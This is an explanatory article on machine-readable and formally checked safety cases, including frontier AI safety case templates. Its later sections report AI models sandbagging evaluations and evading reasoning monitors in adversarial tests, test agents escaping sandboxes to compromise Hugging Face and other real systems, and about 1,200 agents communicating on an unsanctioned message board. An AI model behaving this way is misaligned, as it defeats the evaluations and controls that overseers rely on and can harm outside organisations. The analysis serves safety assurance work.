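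### How often the meaning changes

Experts compared GPT-3.5's translations of 20 sentences from the trolley example with versions that people had corrected, and judged 13 of the translations logically correct. Some of the failures came from the English sentences themselves. For "The trolley can start braking at the appropriate time", the model wrote a formula containing the variable `appropriate_time`, which nothing else in the argument defines.

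This is a very small test on the researchers' own example. In the 2023 version, the model's instructions include one of the test sentences, about maximum speed, along with its correct translation. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so current models would probably do better.

Bloomfield (2025) reports a larger test, conducted with Rushby, in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?* Gemini Pro, a Google model, rewrote 285 anonymized claims from real safety cases as triples of a subject, a verb and an object, then turned each triple back into English for comparison with the original. The new version matched directly for 101 claims and kept the meaning, with minor differences, for 148. For the other 36, about 13%, the meaning had changed or been partly lost.

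| Original wording | What the formal version contained | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" | `complexities` | The kinds of complexity disappeared |
| "internal and external non-nominal conditions" | `postulated_non_nominal_conditions` | "Internal and external" disappeared |
| "Periodic review...", a phrase with no verb | A statement that something "is performed" | A phrase that asserted nothing became a claim |

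The last error may be the most worrying, because the model supplied a claim that the safety case didn't make.

If errors were independent, an error rate of 13% per claim would give an argument with 20 claims only about a 7% chance of being translated with every meaning intact. The true rate could be higher, because nobody wrote correct triples to compare with the model's, and translating back can hide a mistake. Bloomfield gives the example of the phrase "Threat assessment by system architecture". If the model wrongly supplied the verb "is adequate" instead of "is performed", translating the triple back into English would repeat the error. But triples are a crude format, and a richer logic might have kept some of the lost qualifiers. Companies seldom publish their safety cases, so the model is less likely to have seen these claims in training than examples from research papers.

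Bloomfield suggests that a claim that is hard to formalize may be too complex and deserve attention. A failed translation could therefore be an easily obtained sign that the English needs rewriting, even if nobody runs a proof.

Other researchers report similar errors when models translate software requirements. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) compared model-written requirements with existing formal specifications, and the mismatches included two misunderstandings and two missing assumptions. *VeriTrans* (2026), a tool that translates specifications into logic, uses a restricted vocabulary and a model with extra training for the task. Its developers still warn that a misplaced "not" can lead a checker to accept an unsafe system.

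### Reviewing the prose directly

A language model can also suggest defeaters, or reasons to doubt an argument, without translating anything. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) argues that this is a safer use, because a false suggestion creates unnecessary doubt instead of false confidence. Viger belongs to the Toronto group behind the Lean templates.

Three reviewers assessed 171 defeaters that a model had written. About 52% were concrete about what the problem was, where it lay and why it mattered, and only about 5% were beyond repair. In a separate study, eight practitioners used the tool while developing assurance cases and added about 32% of its suggestions to them. People alone found about 23% of the defeaters in that study, and the model alone found about 30%, which suggests that each can catch things the other misses.

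This is the most encouraging evidence for language models in assurance work, although none of these figures is a detection rate, which would have to be measured on an argument with known flaws. Viger's safety argument also depends on engineers having time to read every suggestion. They rejected about two-thirds of them, and reviewing useless suggestions leaves less time for the hazard analysis.

Bloomfield tried to estimate how many defeaters the models were missing. ChatGPT and Gemini Pro each listed defeaters for claims from the report of a project called Hardens, and Bloomfield applied a formula that biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, tag them and release them, then see how many of the next catch have tags:

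N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches, m is the number of fish in both, and N is the estimated total. Greenwell's two human reviewers found 27 and 26 flaws, with eight in common, so the formula gives a total of about 88. That is roughly twice the 45 they found between them. Repeated inferences distort the reviewers' counts, however.

The estimate for the models was about 70 defeaters, when the overall list had about 40. Bloomfield says the figure isn't meaningful in itself. The formula assumes the two searches are independent, but models trained on much the same text will tend to find the same things, which makes m too large and the estimate too low. The models also missed the defeater Bloomfield considered key, although they found the general class it belonged to.

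Viger has also asked models to identify which parts of an argument need revising after a change to the system. A model would not need a formal version of the argument or a record of its links to do this. So far this approach works for very constrained changes, such as replacing one argument pattern with another throughout. If it worked for ordinary engineering changes, one of the better reasons for making arguments machine-readable would be weaker.

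### NASA's assessment

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), Graydon and Lehman of NASA's Langley Research Center asked whether there was "any science behind the buzz" about using language models with assurance arguments, much the same question Graydon had asked about formalization in a 2015 survey. Of the 14 works they found, seven proposed using the models to generate arguments, six to suggest defeaters and four to formalize parts of an argument, with some overlap. Only eight described a test of whether the idea works.

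Four of the works asked a model about notations, for example what elements a goal structure contains. Graydon and Lehman object that the answers are in manuals online. Six tested whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had already written. In one, a model looked for defeaters to 58 propositions about the Large Hadron Collider, and human assessors compared the model's defeaters with the existing ones. The model "completely identified more than half".

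The examples in these tests came from papers published before the models' training ended, so the models may have been repeating what they had read. The examples were also small and academic, and they left out much of what real certification requires. Graydon and Lehman conclude that the studies did not show that the models are effective. They also want the models compared with better alternatives than an unaided engineer, such as an engineer with a checklist of common defeaters.

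*Trusta*'s largest experiment has the same weakness, because its participants reproduced existing arguments rather than finding flaws in them. Sixty experts, developers and students tried to reconstruct fragments of assurance cases from published papers, and half of them had help from a language model. They worked on each fragment until a commercial program rated their text as similar enough to the original. Chen and colleagues report that the tool cut working time by more than half and brought students close to the level of unaided experts.

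A revision can also score high on similarity despite containing a dangerous mistake. In one original fragment, the stated reason the goods won't slide is that the shelf can provide more friction than braking requires. Chen and colleagues present a person's revision of this fragment as an example of human improvement, but it gives the opposite reason, that braking requires more friction than the shelf can provide, in which case the goods would slide. The revision scored 92 out of 100, while a machine-made paraphrase meant to preserve the original meaning scored only 82.

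Newer systems try to give models better material by drawing on the product's own documents. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) criticizes most existing approaches for relying instead on what the model already knows, which produces arguments that are "syntactically valid but semantically unsound". Retrieving the documents should help a model cite real test reports, but people would still have to judge whether those reports are adequate.

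### Cheap to write and easy to believe

Even when a language model's translation takes almost no effort to produce, someone still has to check it against the original sentence. Chen and colleagues point out that safety engineers often don't know the formal syntax, and argue that correcting a draft is easier for them than writing one from scratch. That is probably true, but the engineers who most need the draft are also the least able to see that `==` should have been `<=`. Translating the formula back into English would help them only if the error were still noticeable in the English.

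Graydon and Lehman doubt that language models would save much work, because the hard part of an assurance argument is the thinking, and a model can only automate "some typing". This may underrate the models, since people hadn't thought of some of the defeaters in Viger's study. Their stronger objection is that supervising a model is a different task from writing an argument, and nobody knows how well people do it.

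Bloomfield, like Habli and colleagues, thinks engineers may gain understanding from struggling to write a safety case, and that automation could take this away. Bloomfield also warns that the models are "articulate and persuasive" and could reduce scrutiny. In Viger's example, an engineer asks a model whether a vehicle's automatic braking is safe at night, and the model answers that it is, because of the infrared sensors. The vehicle has none, but the engineer might not check.

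Defeaters can create the same false confidence. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording the reasons for raising and dismissing each doubt. A model could write 50 weak objections and 50 convincing replies in a few minutes, and the finished case would look as if it had survived a thorough review.

Researchers could measure unearned trust by giving engineers pairs of sentences and formulas, some with a condition missing from the formula, and telling half of the engineers that a solver had found no errors. If that half missed more of the bad translations than the other half, hearing the solver's result would be making the human check worse.

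## How proposed machine-readable safety cases for frontier AI work

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Developers train them on large amounts of data instead of programming their behavior, so there is no full specification to check them against. Some researchers want safety cases for these models that software can update, calculate with or partly prove. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call the debate over safety cases for frontier AI nascent, and the machine-readable versions are mostly proposals.

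### Why developers and governments want safety cases

Many frontier developers already have a safety framework, a company-wide policy that lists dangerous capabilities to test for and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. A model can comply with the framework and still be dangerous, for example if the company set a capability threshold too high. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue that a safety case must also defend the thresholds and explain why a particular model is safe enough in a particular setting. They expect that writing the argument down will help developers and outside reviewers find mistakes in risk assessments. Regulators might like that a company could choose the tests that suit its model, as long as it could justify them. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that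 critics say safety cases create false assurance.

OpenAI has extended its safety requirements from release back into training. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and during development only for models at the higher "Critical" level. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. That September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because matching the rigor of safety cases for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

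Under OpenAI's proposed guidelines for training frontier AI, several senior leaders would review the safety case for a training run, and any one of them could veto the run, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The guidelines don't cover deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases, and that a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use and from internal use to release.

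OpenAI has also signed agreements with four outside assessors, and one of them, Transluce, will see safety case documentation. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi objects that the assessors will have much less access than employees, although OpenAI's chief executive had promised employee-level access. He adds that none of the assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

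No laboratory or regulator appears to require a machine-readable safety case. OpenAI proposes documentation that executives can review, and a well-organized text document could suffice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under California's frontier AI law and the EU AI Act, is a prose document. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, and that body could produce a common format.

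### Why the case has to keep up with the model

Buhl, Sett and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The case has to show that the model's chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below one in ten million per year. It allows for a year of improvements in how people prompt the model and in the software around it, and for further training using up to 10% of the original run's computation. Once the model passes these limits, its developer must prepare a new safety case.

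Software could enforce part of this rule. The original run used 10²⁶ operations, so a program could monitor the computing logs and raise an alarm when further training reached 10²⁵. Software would have much more trouble detecting whether users had discovered a year's worth of better prompts in four months.

New versions of a model can arrive quickly. OpenAI canceled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that organizations that build on someone else's model may not control when it changes. For example, a government department could finish a safety case for a tool that evaluates tenders, and the supplier could then replace the model inside it.

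Under one of OpenAI's September guidelines, the developer of a model that turns out to be misaligned should be able to find everything the model contributed to, such as training data it generated or other models' work it graded. Stored links would be particularly useful for this because a program could use them to produce the list in seconds, while people searching through old reports might take weeks and miss some.

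The proposals give software different jobs, and the informal templates in the last row are there for comparison.

| Approach | Machine-checked | Only machine-readable |
|---|---|---|
| Store claims and links | Whether each link joins permitted kinds of element, and whether a recorded version has changed | What the claims mean, and why the evidence supports them |
| Calculate with claims | Whether a record matches a file, whether a score passes a threshold, and the arithmetic that combines scores | What the test measured, and under which conditions |
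| Prove a claim about a model of the world | Whether the specification holds in that model | The reasons for thinking that the model resembles the world |
| Fill in an informal template | Nothing | Nothing, unless somebody enters it into a suitable tool |

### Storing the argument so that software can find stale evidence

The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry standards body, publishes SACM, the storage standard that Isabelle/SACM uses. Suppose a company claims that its model refuses requests for help with stealing from a bank. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* provides these elements, among others, for recording the argument:

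- a `Claim` with the sentence about refusals;
- an `ArtifactReference` that points to a report on tests of version 12 of the model;
- an `AssertedEvidence` link from the report to the claim;
- an `AssertedContext` link that limits the claim to people who use the model through the public website.

Software can check that an `AssertedEvidence` link starts at an artifact reference, as the standard requires. It would reject a link that started at another claim, but it would accept one that started at a reference to an irrelevant artifact. OMG notes that declaring such a link is itself an assertion by the user.

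The stored links become more useful when the company trains version 13. A tool could detect that the report is about version 12, mark the evidence for rechecking, and follow the links upward to find every claim that depends on it. A person would then decide whether the old tests still apply or need to be rerun. SACM provides places to record all this, but somebody has to write the rule that compares version numbers.

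In OMG's draft text for version 2.4, the status label `recheck` marks an element that seems consistent for now but needs to be checked again, and `needsRevision` marks one that somebody must change. The labels draw on *Checkable Safety Arguments*, a 2024 white paper by Carmen Cârlan about keeping safety arguments consistent with the systems they describe. Lee and colleagues want to build on the same idea by linking claims about AI systems to live measurements.

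The draft also lets assessors record whether they used opinion, the logic of the inferences, or a stated rule to decide if a claim is defeated. The default is opinion, and a new element counts as undefeated unless somebody changes its status, so a manager who sees a screen of undefeated claims would need to check whether anybody has examined them.

This kind of updating may save less work for AI models than for machines with separate parts. If engineers replace an aircraft's valve, the links may show that only a few claims depend on it. But nearly everything a language model does depends on the same set of parameters, so any further training could make every earlier test of its behavior out of date. A careful tool would mark almost the whole case for rechecking after each update, unless there was reason to think that, for example, training the model to refuse to help with bank theft hadn't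 changed how it writes code. The links should help more with the parts around the model, such as monitoring systems, access rules and the isolated environments in which it runs.

### Calculating with safety claims

Xiaofei Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, proposes the Composable Assurance Framework (CAF). Software would recalculate the safety case whenever a company changes its AI system. The framework's basic unit is the Formal Safety Assertion, a record with six fields. Zhao's example is an image classifier tested with adversarial attacks, which are small changes to a picture meant to make the classifier mislabel it.

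| Field | Zhao's example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Property | `Robustness.Adv.L2` | Identifies the quality in question |
| Description | Robustness against a type of adversarial attack | Explains the property to people |
| Metric | Accuracy under a set of attacks called AutoAttack | Defines the measurement |
| Value | 0.85 | Gives the result |
| Evidence | A hash of the model file, and the location of the test log | Ties the result to one exact model |
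| Context | The model's architecture, the set of images and the software version | Limits where the result applies |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. Software can therefore detect if someone attaches last month's test result to this month's model. This is a useful check that a written report lacks, but it can't show whether the test was good. Zhao's list of properties suitable for these records includes the absence of "deceptive circuits", which is much harder to test than accuracy.

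Zhao then gives rules for working out new records from old ones. The fullest example is a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. It starts with 8,000 documents rated 95% accurate, and the company adds 2,000 from a less reliable source, rated 80%. The software calculates a weighted average:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

The 0.92 in the record is correct if the ratings give the share of accurate documents and the two sets don't overlap. But users see only the documents that the chatbot finds for their questions. If half of the questions lead to the new documents, the average accuracy of what users see is 87.5%, and people who ask only about the new topic get 80%, but the record still contains 0.92. Graydon and Holloway found a similar problem in methods that average confidence, where high confidence in some subclaims hides low confidence in another.

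Zhao offers another rule for two classifiers that vote, with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6. The rule gives the pair the lower score, 0.6. Zhao calls this conservative, but the combined score could be as low as 0.4 if the pair is right only when both classifiers are right and they fail on different pictures.

The rules for dependencies are closest to an assurance argument. Zhao defines the claim that the chatbot is truthful as follows:

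`IsValid(Truthful)` ⇒ `IsVerified(Data.Accuracy)` ∧ `IsVerified(Retrieval.Recall@5)`

Recall@5 measures how much of the relevant material appears in the chatbot's first five search results. The formula literally means that if the truthfulness claim is valid, then somebody has verified the data and the search. Zhao's deployment check seems to use the formula in reverse, accepting the chatbot as truthful once both checks pass. That would be the fallacy "if A then B; B; therefore A". A proof checker would reject this step, which is a small point in favor of Rushby's approach. Reversing the implication would make the step valid, but the new rule would be false, because a chatbot can find an accurate document and then misreport it.

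Zhao's evaluation is a walk-through of this one chatbot, with invented numbers. After some weeks in use, the chatbot's rate of factual errors rises from 2% to 5%. The company's policy requires a rate below 3%, so the software alerts an engineer, and because the rate is also above 4%, it automatically restores the previous version. However, Zhao attributes the errors to users asking about topics the documents don't cover well, and nothing in the example suggests the previous version would answer those questions better. The 5% also comes from a sample of 1,000 answers, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 3.7% and 6.4%, and might therefore be below the 4% limit for restoring the old version.

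The walk-through shows that the parts of the framework can fit together. Zhao describes it as a proof of concept and doesn't compare CAF with another method or report how many unsafe releases it stopped. Zhao bases the claim that CAF would run quickly on an analysis of how the work grows with the size of the graph, not on timings from a large project. Zhao expects CAF to work best with evidence that is certain and easy to measure. For other evidence, Zhao suggests storing ranges instead of single values and requiring signed expert approval for matters such as ethics. The signed approval has the same role as `good_doc` in Rushby's scheme.

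### Proving a claim about a model of the world

A more ambitious proposal aims for AI systems whose safety people can prove. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe three components:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world;
- a safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable;
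- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, in a form that others can check.

The guarantee can be a probability. For a small limit ε, the verifier would have to prove

P(the system violates the specification, given the world model) ≤ ε.

Suppose an AI system controls the valves of a water tank. The world model describes how the valves and the flow of water change the level, and the specification requires the level to stay below the rim. The verifier proves that no sequence of valve settings the AI system might choose will make the tank overflow. If the world model leaves out heavy rain, the tank may overflow even though the proof is correct.

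As with Tokeneer, people would still have to judge whether the model matches reality and whether the specification expresses what they want. These judgments would be far harder for a general-purpose chatbot, because the world model would have to cover what millions of people do with the chatbot's answers, and the specification would have to define harm. Language models could draft the world model and the specification, but somebody would have to check that the drafts mean what people intended.

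Existing proofs cover much smaller problems. Zhao cites Reluplex, a tool that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used to prove properties of neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network had only 300 simple computing units, while Buhl and colleagues' hypothetical model has a trillion parameters. The proofs cover only the advice a network gives for a range of inputs, not what happens to the aircraft afterwards. In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began its Safeguarded AI program to develop tools for the wider aim. There appears to be no proof of this kind for a whole frontier model.

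Proofs about simpler safeguards around a model, like the deadlock proof for the underwater vehicle's safety component, are more feasible in the near term. For a frontier model, engineers might prove that a program controlling network access never opens a forbidden connection. The proof wouldn't cover harm the model could do through permitted connections, but engineers can define "forbidden" exactly here, which they can't yet do for "harmful".

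### Informal templates

Most published work on safety cases for frontier AI is structured but doesn't use formal logic. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute distinguish sketches, which are best guesses at an argument for a particular system, from templates, which are rough arguments that a developer can fill in. A common starting point is the inability argument, that a model is safe because it couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried.

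Lee and colleagues provide a larger collection of templates based on claims, arguments and evidence. They classify arguments into five types and evidence into seven families, including test results, expert judgment and formal methods. They also offer patterns for common problems with AI. For example, there may be no list of correct decisions for testing a system that evaluates tenders, so its developer might argue that the system does no worse than the existing process. Even if the developer fills in the template correctly, a reviewer would still need to ask whether the existing process was good enough.

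These templates are easier to read than Zhao's records or a proof, and developers can use them for evidence that can't sensibly be scored. They can also be a step toward automation. Lee and colleagues propose a Builder that would update a case after each round of tests, a Validator that regulators could use to check whether the case is complete and consistent, and a Registry that would store approved versions. A Validator is well suited to checking that every claim has some evidence attached, but a person would still need to decide whether a comparison with human evaluators is fair.

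### What the AI Security Institute doesn't yet know

The institute published its list of open questions before February 2025, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how to write robust arguments that frontier AI systems are safe. The open questions included how to specify the top-level claim, which notation works best for frontier AI, how to quantify confidence in the arguments, and how far arguments and evaluations generalize.

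A company can store links in SACM without settling all of these questions, because SACM doesn't depend on one graphical notation or require a confidence figure. CAF requires more of the answers in advance, because someone has to choose the scores, the rules for combining them and the thresholds. If those choices are wrong, the software will apply them to every new version of the model.

Buhl, Hilton and colleagues also ask whether future models could "sandbag" evaluations by deliberately hiding what they can do. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's September guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognize they are being tested. In CAF, a model that hid a dangerous capability during a test could still have a record with a correct hash, a complete log and a score on the safe side of the threshold.

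## What formal checking would catch in a frontier AI safety case

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an argument that an AI model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks because it isn't capable enough. Barrett and colleagues later tried Bloomfield and Rushby's method on this template. The template is now partly historical, because at least one model is too capable for the argument to apply. But it is detailed enough to show which mistakes a checker would catch, and events in 2026 have tested several of its premises.

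### The argument as a short deduction

The template starts from risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. The main example is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, who wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the AI model can't raise this person to the level of someone with one to three years' experience in cybersecurity. Evaluators test the claim with proxy tasks, which stand in for real attacks. The proxy tasks in this example are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find text hidden in a computer system.

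Goemans and colleagues wrote their template in ordinary English. The symbolic version below only illustrates its core. M is the AI model, R is the list of risk models (routes to harm), and t(r) is the set of proxy tasks for route r. Passing means scoring above the threshold for that route.

| Premise | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | `harm(M)` ⇒ `can(M, r)` for some r in R | If the model can cause serious cyber harm, it can do so by a listed route. |
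| Proxy | `can(M, r)` ⇒ `able(M, t(r))` for every r in R | The tasks are no harder than the real routes. |
| Elicitation | `able(M, t(r))` ⇒ `passed(M, t(r))` for every r in R | Testing drew out the model's full ability. |
| Result | not `passed(M, t(r))` for every r in R | The model failed the tasks. |

To derive the conclusion, suppose the model can cause serious harm. The coverage premise then implies that it can follow at least one listed route. The proxy premise implies that it can pass the tasks for that route, and the elicitation premise implies that it did pass them. This contradicts the test results, so the model can't cause serious harm.

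Proxy tasks can be easier than a real attack without weakening the argument, because a model that fails an easier task is even less likely to manage the attack. But if the tasks are harder, failure is no evidence that the model couldn't carry out the attack. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the model is bad at.

They also warn that some of the template's claims could turn out to be false. Buhl and colleagues sketched a similar inability argument and don't claim that it would be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems.

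### A gap between two definitions

Formalizing the template would expose at least one flaw. Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks into "conventional" and "novel" and treat it as logically true that the two groups cover every attack, since they are opposites. But their glossary doesn't define them as opposites. A conventional attack uses techniques that are well understood and currently observed, while a novel attack relies on speculative AI capabilities for methods that are currently unknown. An attack by a method that people have observed but don't understand well fits neither definition.

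A prover given these definitions would fail to derive that every attack is either conventional or novel. The obvious repair is to define a novel attack as any attack that isn't conventional. The developer's monitoring for novel attacks would then have to cover more than the original definition suggests. A careful reader could find the same gap by comparing the two glossary entries, but reviewers may not look because the template marks the claim as needing no evidence.

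The numbering also has a small error. The claim about inadequate testing effort is C8.1 in one paragraph but C7.1 in the next, and C7.1 is the number of the claim about test results. Software that compared each number with its claim could catch this error, which doesn't harm the argument.

### Breaking the argument on purpose

The next table shows what happens if someone damages the short deduction in six ways.

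| Change | Would an automatic check catch it? |
|---|---|
| Delete the proxy premise for one route | Yes. The proof fails, because the model might manage the attack but fail a harder exercise. |
| Support the elicitation premise with a safety review that relies on the argument's own conclusion | Yes, if the tool stores the links and looks for loops. |
| Use test results for version 12 of the model in a case for version 13 | Yes, if the records include the version. |
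| Leave a serious route out of R | No. The proof succeeds and needs fewer test results. |
| Test the model with poor prompts and no tools | No. The proof succeeds. |
| Test a model that deliberately fails | No. The proof succeeds. |

The change of version would make the proof fail, because the premises would be about `M12` and the conclusion about `M13`. If the author had written `M` for both, the proof would succeed. An author in a hurry could also make it succeed by adding the premise that version 13 is no more capable than version 12, which might be false.

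The last three changes make a premise false without changing the argument's form, so no check of form can detect them. By 2026 there was evidence about each of them for frontier AI.

### A route missing from the list

Every risk model in the template has a human attacker. Goemans and colleagues mention AI systems that act autonomously but describe such threats as speculative and leave them to future research. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published shortly before releasing GPT-6 Astra, treats them as a present danger. OpenAI says a model with Astra's abilities could cause severe cyber harm if malicious people used it or if it took unauthorized actions itself. Unauthorized actions can happen during development as well as after release.

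The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was of the second kind. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, it happened during internal cybersecurity evaluations. It involved no human attacker, so a developer could have proved the template's conclusion for every attacker on the list without ruling out the incident. The template is also designed for decisions about deployment, but the danger arose in testing.

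If someone now added "the model acts without authorization" to R, the proof would fail until the safety case included tasks and results for that route too. This is a benefit of keeping the list in a form that software can read. But it wouldn't have helped in 2024, because Goemans and colleagues had already considered the route and left it out of scope.

### Tests that don't bring out the model's ability

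The elicitation premise is that the model does in testing whatever it could do for a determined user. Goemans and colleagues cite several studies in which better prompts, access to tools or further training greatly improved a model's performance. For the most demanding risk models, they recommend that testers keep trying until no known method is likely to improve performance much. Even this may not be enough, since some attackers keep their methods secret and a state may have better training data than the testers. They therefore propose setting the threshold low enough to leave a margin. Their evidence dates from 2024 and earlier, so it shows that weak elicitation is a known problem but not how large it is for current models.

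The number of attempts also matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time. A tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but a user who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. The template allows even its least skilled attackers several weeks for an operation.

Refusals can also mislead testers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed help with cyberattacks. A tester who counted these refusals as failures would be measuring the model's willingness to help rather than its ability. OpenAI notes that its charts of Astra's cyber abilities show the model with the access OpenAI gives approved defenders, not its default form. A safety case needs a similar note beside every result, because the symbol `passed` doesn't show which form of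 the model was tested.

### A model that underperforms on purpose

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that frontier models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming in an evaluation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model can do this undetected by the systems that monitor its written reasoning. OpenAI found this in adversarial tests that pushed the model to evade the monitors, so the finding doesn't show that Astra underperforms of its own accord. OpenAI's other evaluations found Astra less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions.

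The finding still weakens one kind of evidence for the elicitation premise. If the monitors miss sandbagging, they are nearly as likely to report none for a sandbagging model as for an honest one, so such a report would score close to zero on Good's measure. Goemans and colleagues suggest another test, training the model on examples of successful solutions to see whether its scores jump. They acknowledge that this can fail too, for example if the examples don't suit the way the model solves problems.

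### When the model passes

For Astra, an inability argument fails at a more basic level. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. On September 1, it placed Astra at the Critical level, the first of its models to reach it. OpenAI says that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find new weaknesses in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human guidance. No developer can honestly claim that such a model cannot help a data analyst. A prover given the true results would fail to derive the argument's conclusion, but anyone who had read the results would already know that the conclusion didn't follow.

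OpenAI instead based its case for release on its safeguards, which it believes sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. Goemans and colleagues call an argument "control" if it relies on safeguards around the model, and "trustworthiness" if it relies on the model's consistent good behavior. Both can be written as deductions, but they need different premises.

- A control argument might need the premise that monitors detect unauthorized actions in time to stop them. OpenAI's safety overview contains a reason to doubt this, since Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain sabotage tasks.
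- A trustworthiness argument needs the premise that the model behaves the same way outside tests. OpenAI gave models very hard tasks along with an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. That is encouraging, but only to the extent that Astra wasn't responding to signs of a test.

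The worry about behavior under test therefore remains when the inability argument no longer applies, and a proof checker can't resolve it in the new arguments either.

### Test environments that people wrongly thought were isolated

Testing a model for dangerous abilities also relies on the test itself being harmless, a premise missing from the short deduction. In 2026, this premise proved false at three or more companies.

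OpenAI tests some models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that it says restrict a model's ability to affect the outside world. It says it also disabled internet access for some tasks while still letting models install certain software. The models in the July evaluations got around the controls and reached Hugging Face's systems. The assumption that agents were isolated from one another also failed. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of them had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board.

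Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity evaluations. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 runs in which its models might have been able to reach the internet. In six of them, models had gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to three organizations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that the cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, which left the environment connected. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that Meta said its models had also hacked real systems in tests before release.

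| Company | What people assumed | What proved untrue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The controls kept the models off the internet. | The models got around the controls. |
| OpenAI | The agents couldn't communicate with one another. | About 1,200 of them did. |
| Anthropic | The environment had no internet connection. | It had one. |

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but an argument with the premise `isolated(environment)` relies on that premise being true in every run. A prover would have accepted the premise at both OpenAI and Anthropic because somebody had asserted it.

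A different kind of automatic check might have helped Anthropic. Before each batch of tests, a program could try to reach the internet from inside the environment and block the tests if it succeeded. This would probably have exposed a connection that nobody knew about. It might not have helped OpenAI, whose models found a way past existing barriers.

METR's finding also affects how much evidence the test results provide. Evaluators who combine the results of 1,200 runs often treat them as independent. If the agents share what they learn, the results may contain far less information than 1,200 independent runs would.

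OpenAI admitted that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios. In an Assurance 2.0 case, an engineer could have attached such a signal to the isolation premise as a defeater, and the tool would then have marked every claim that depended on isolation as unsupported. But somebody would first have had to recognize what the signal meant, and managers would have had to treat the unsupported claim as a reason to stop testing.

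### Hazard analysis or consistency checks

Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for frontier AI use the name of an established engineering method but too little of its substance. They object to developers arguing that a finished model is safe because the developers can't find anything wrong with it. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because they didn't crash in tests. They want AI developers to begin by identifying hazards, then eliminate them where possible and reduce the likelihood or severity of the rest. Developers would record this work in a hazard log, and a designated "risk owner" would decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

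The 2026 incidents support their emphasis on development, since the harm occurred in testing. Their example is less useful for finding hazards. It covers two of what they say are many, deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developers' aims) and help with weapons of mass destruction.

They also criticize the 2024 template for supporting its claim about novel cyberattacks directly with evidence, without an argument for why the evidence is enough. A syntax checker could easily miss this, because GSN allows a claim to rest directly on evidence. A stricter rule could require an explanation, but any sentence would satisfy it. Barrett and colleagues try to spell out this part of the argument with their seven-day shutdown claim.

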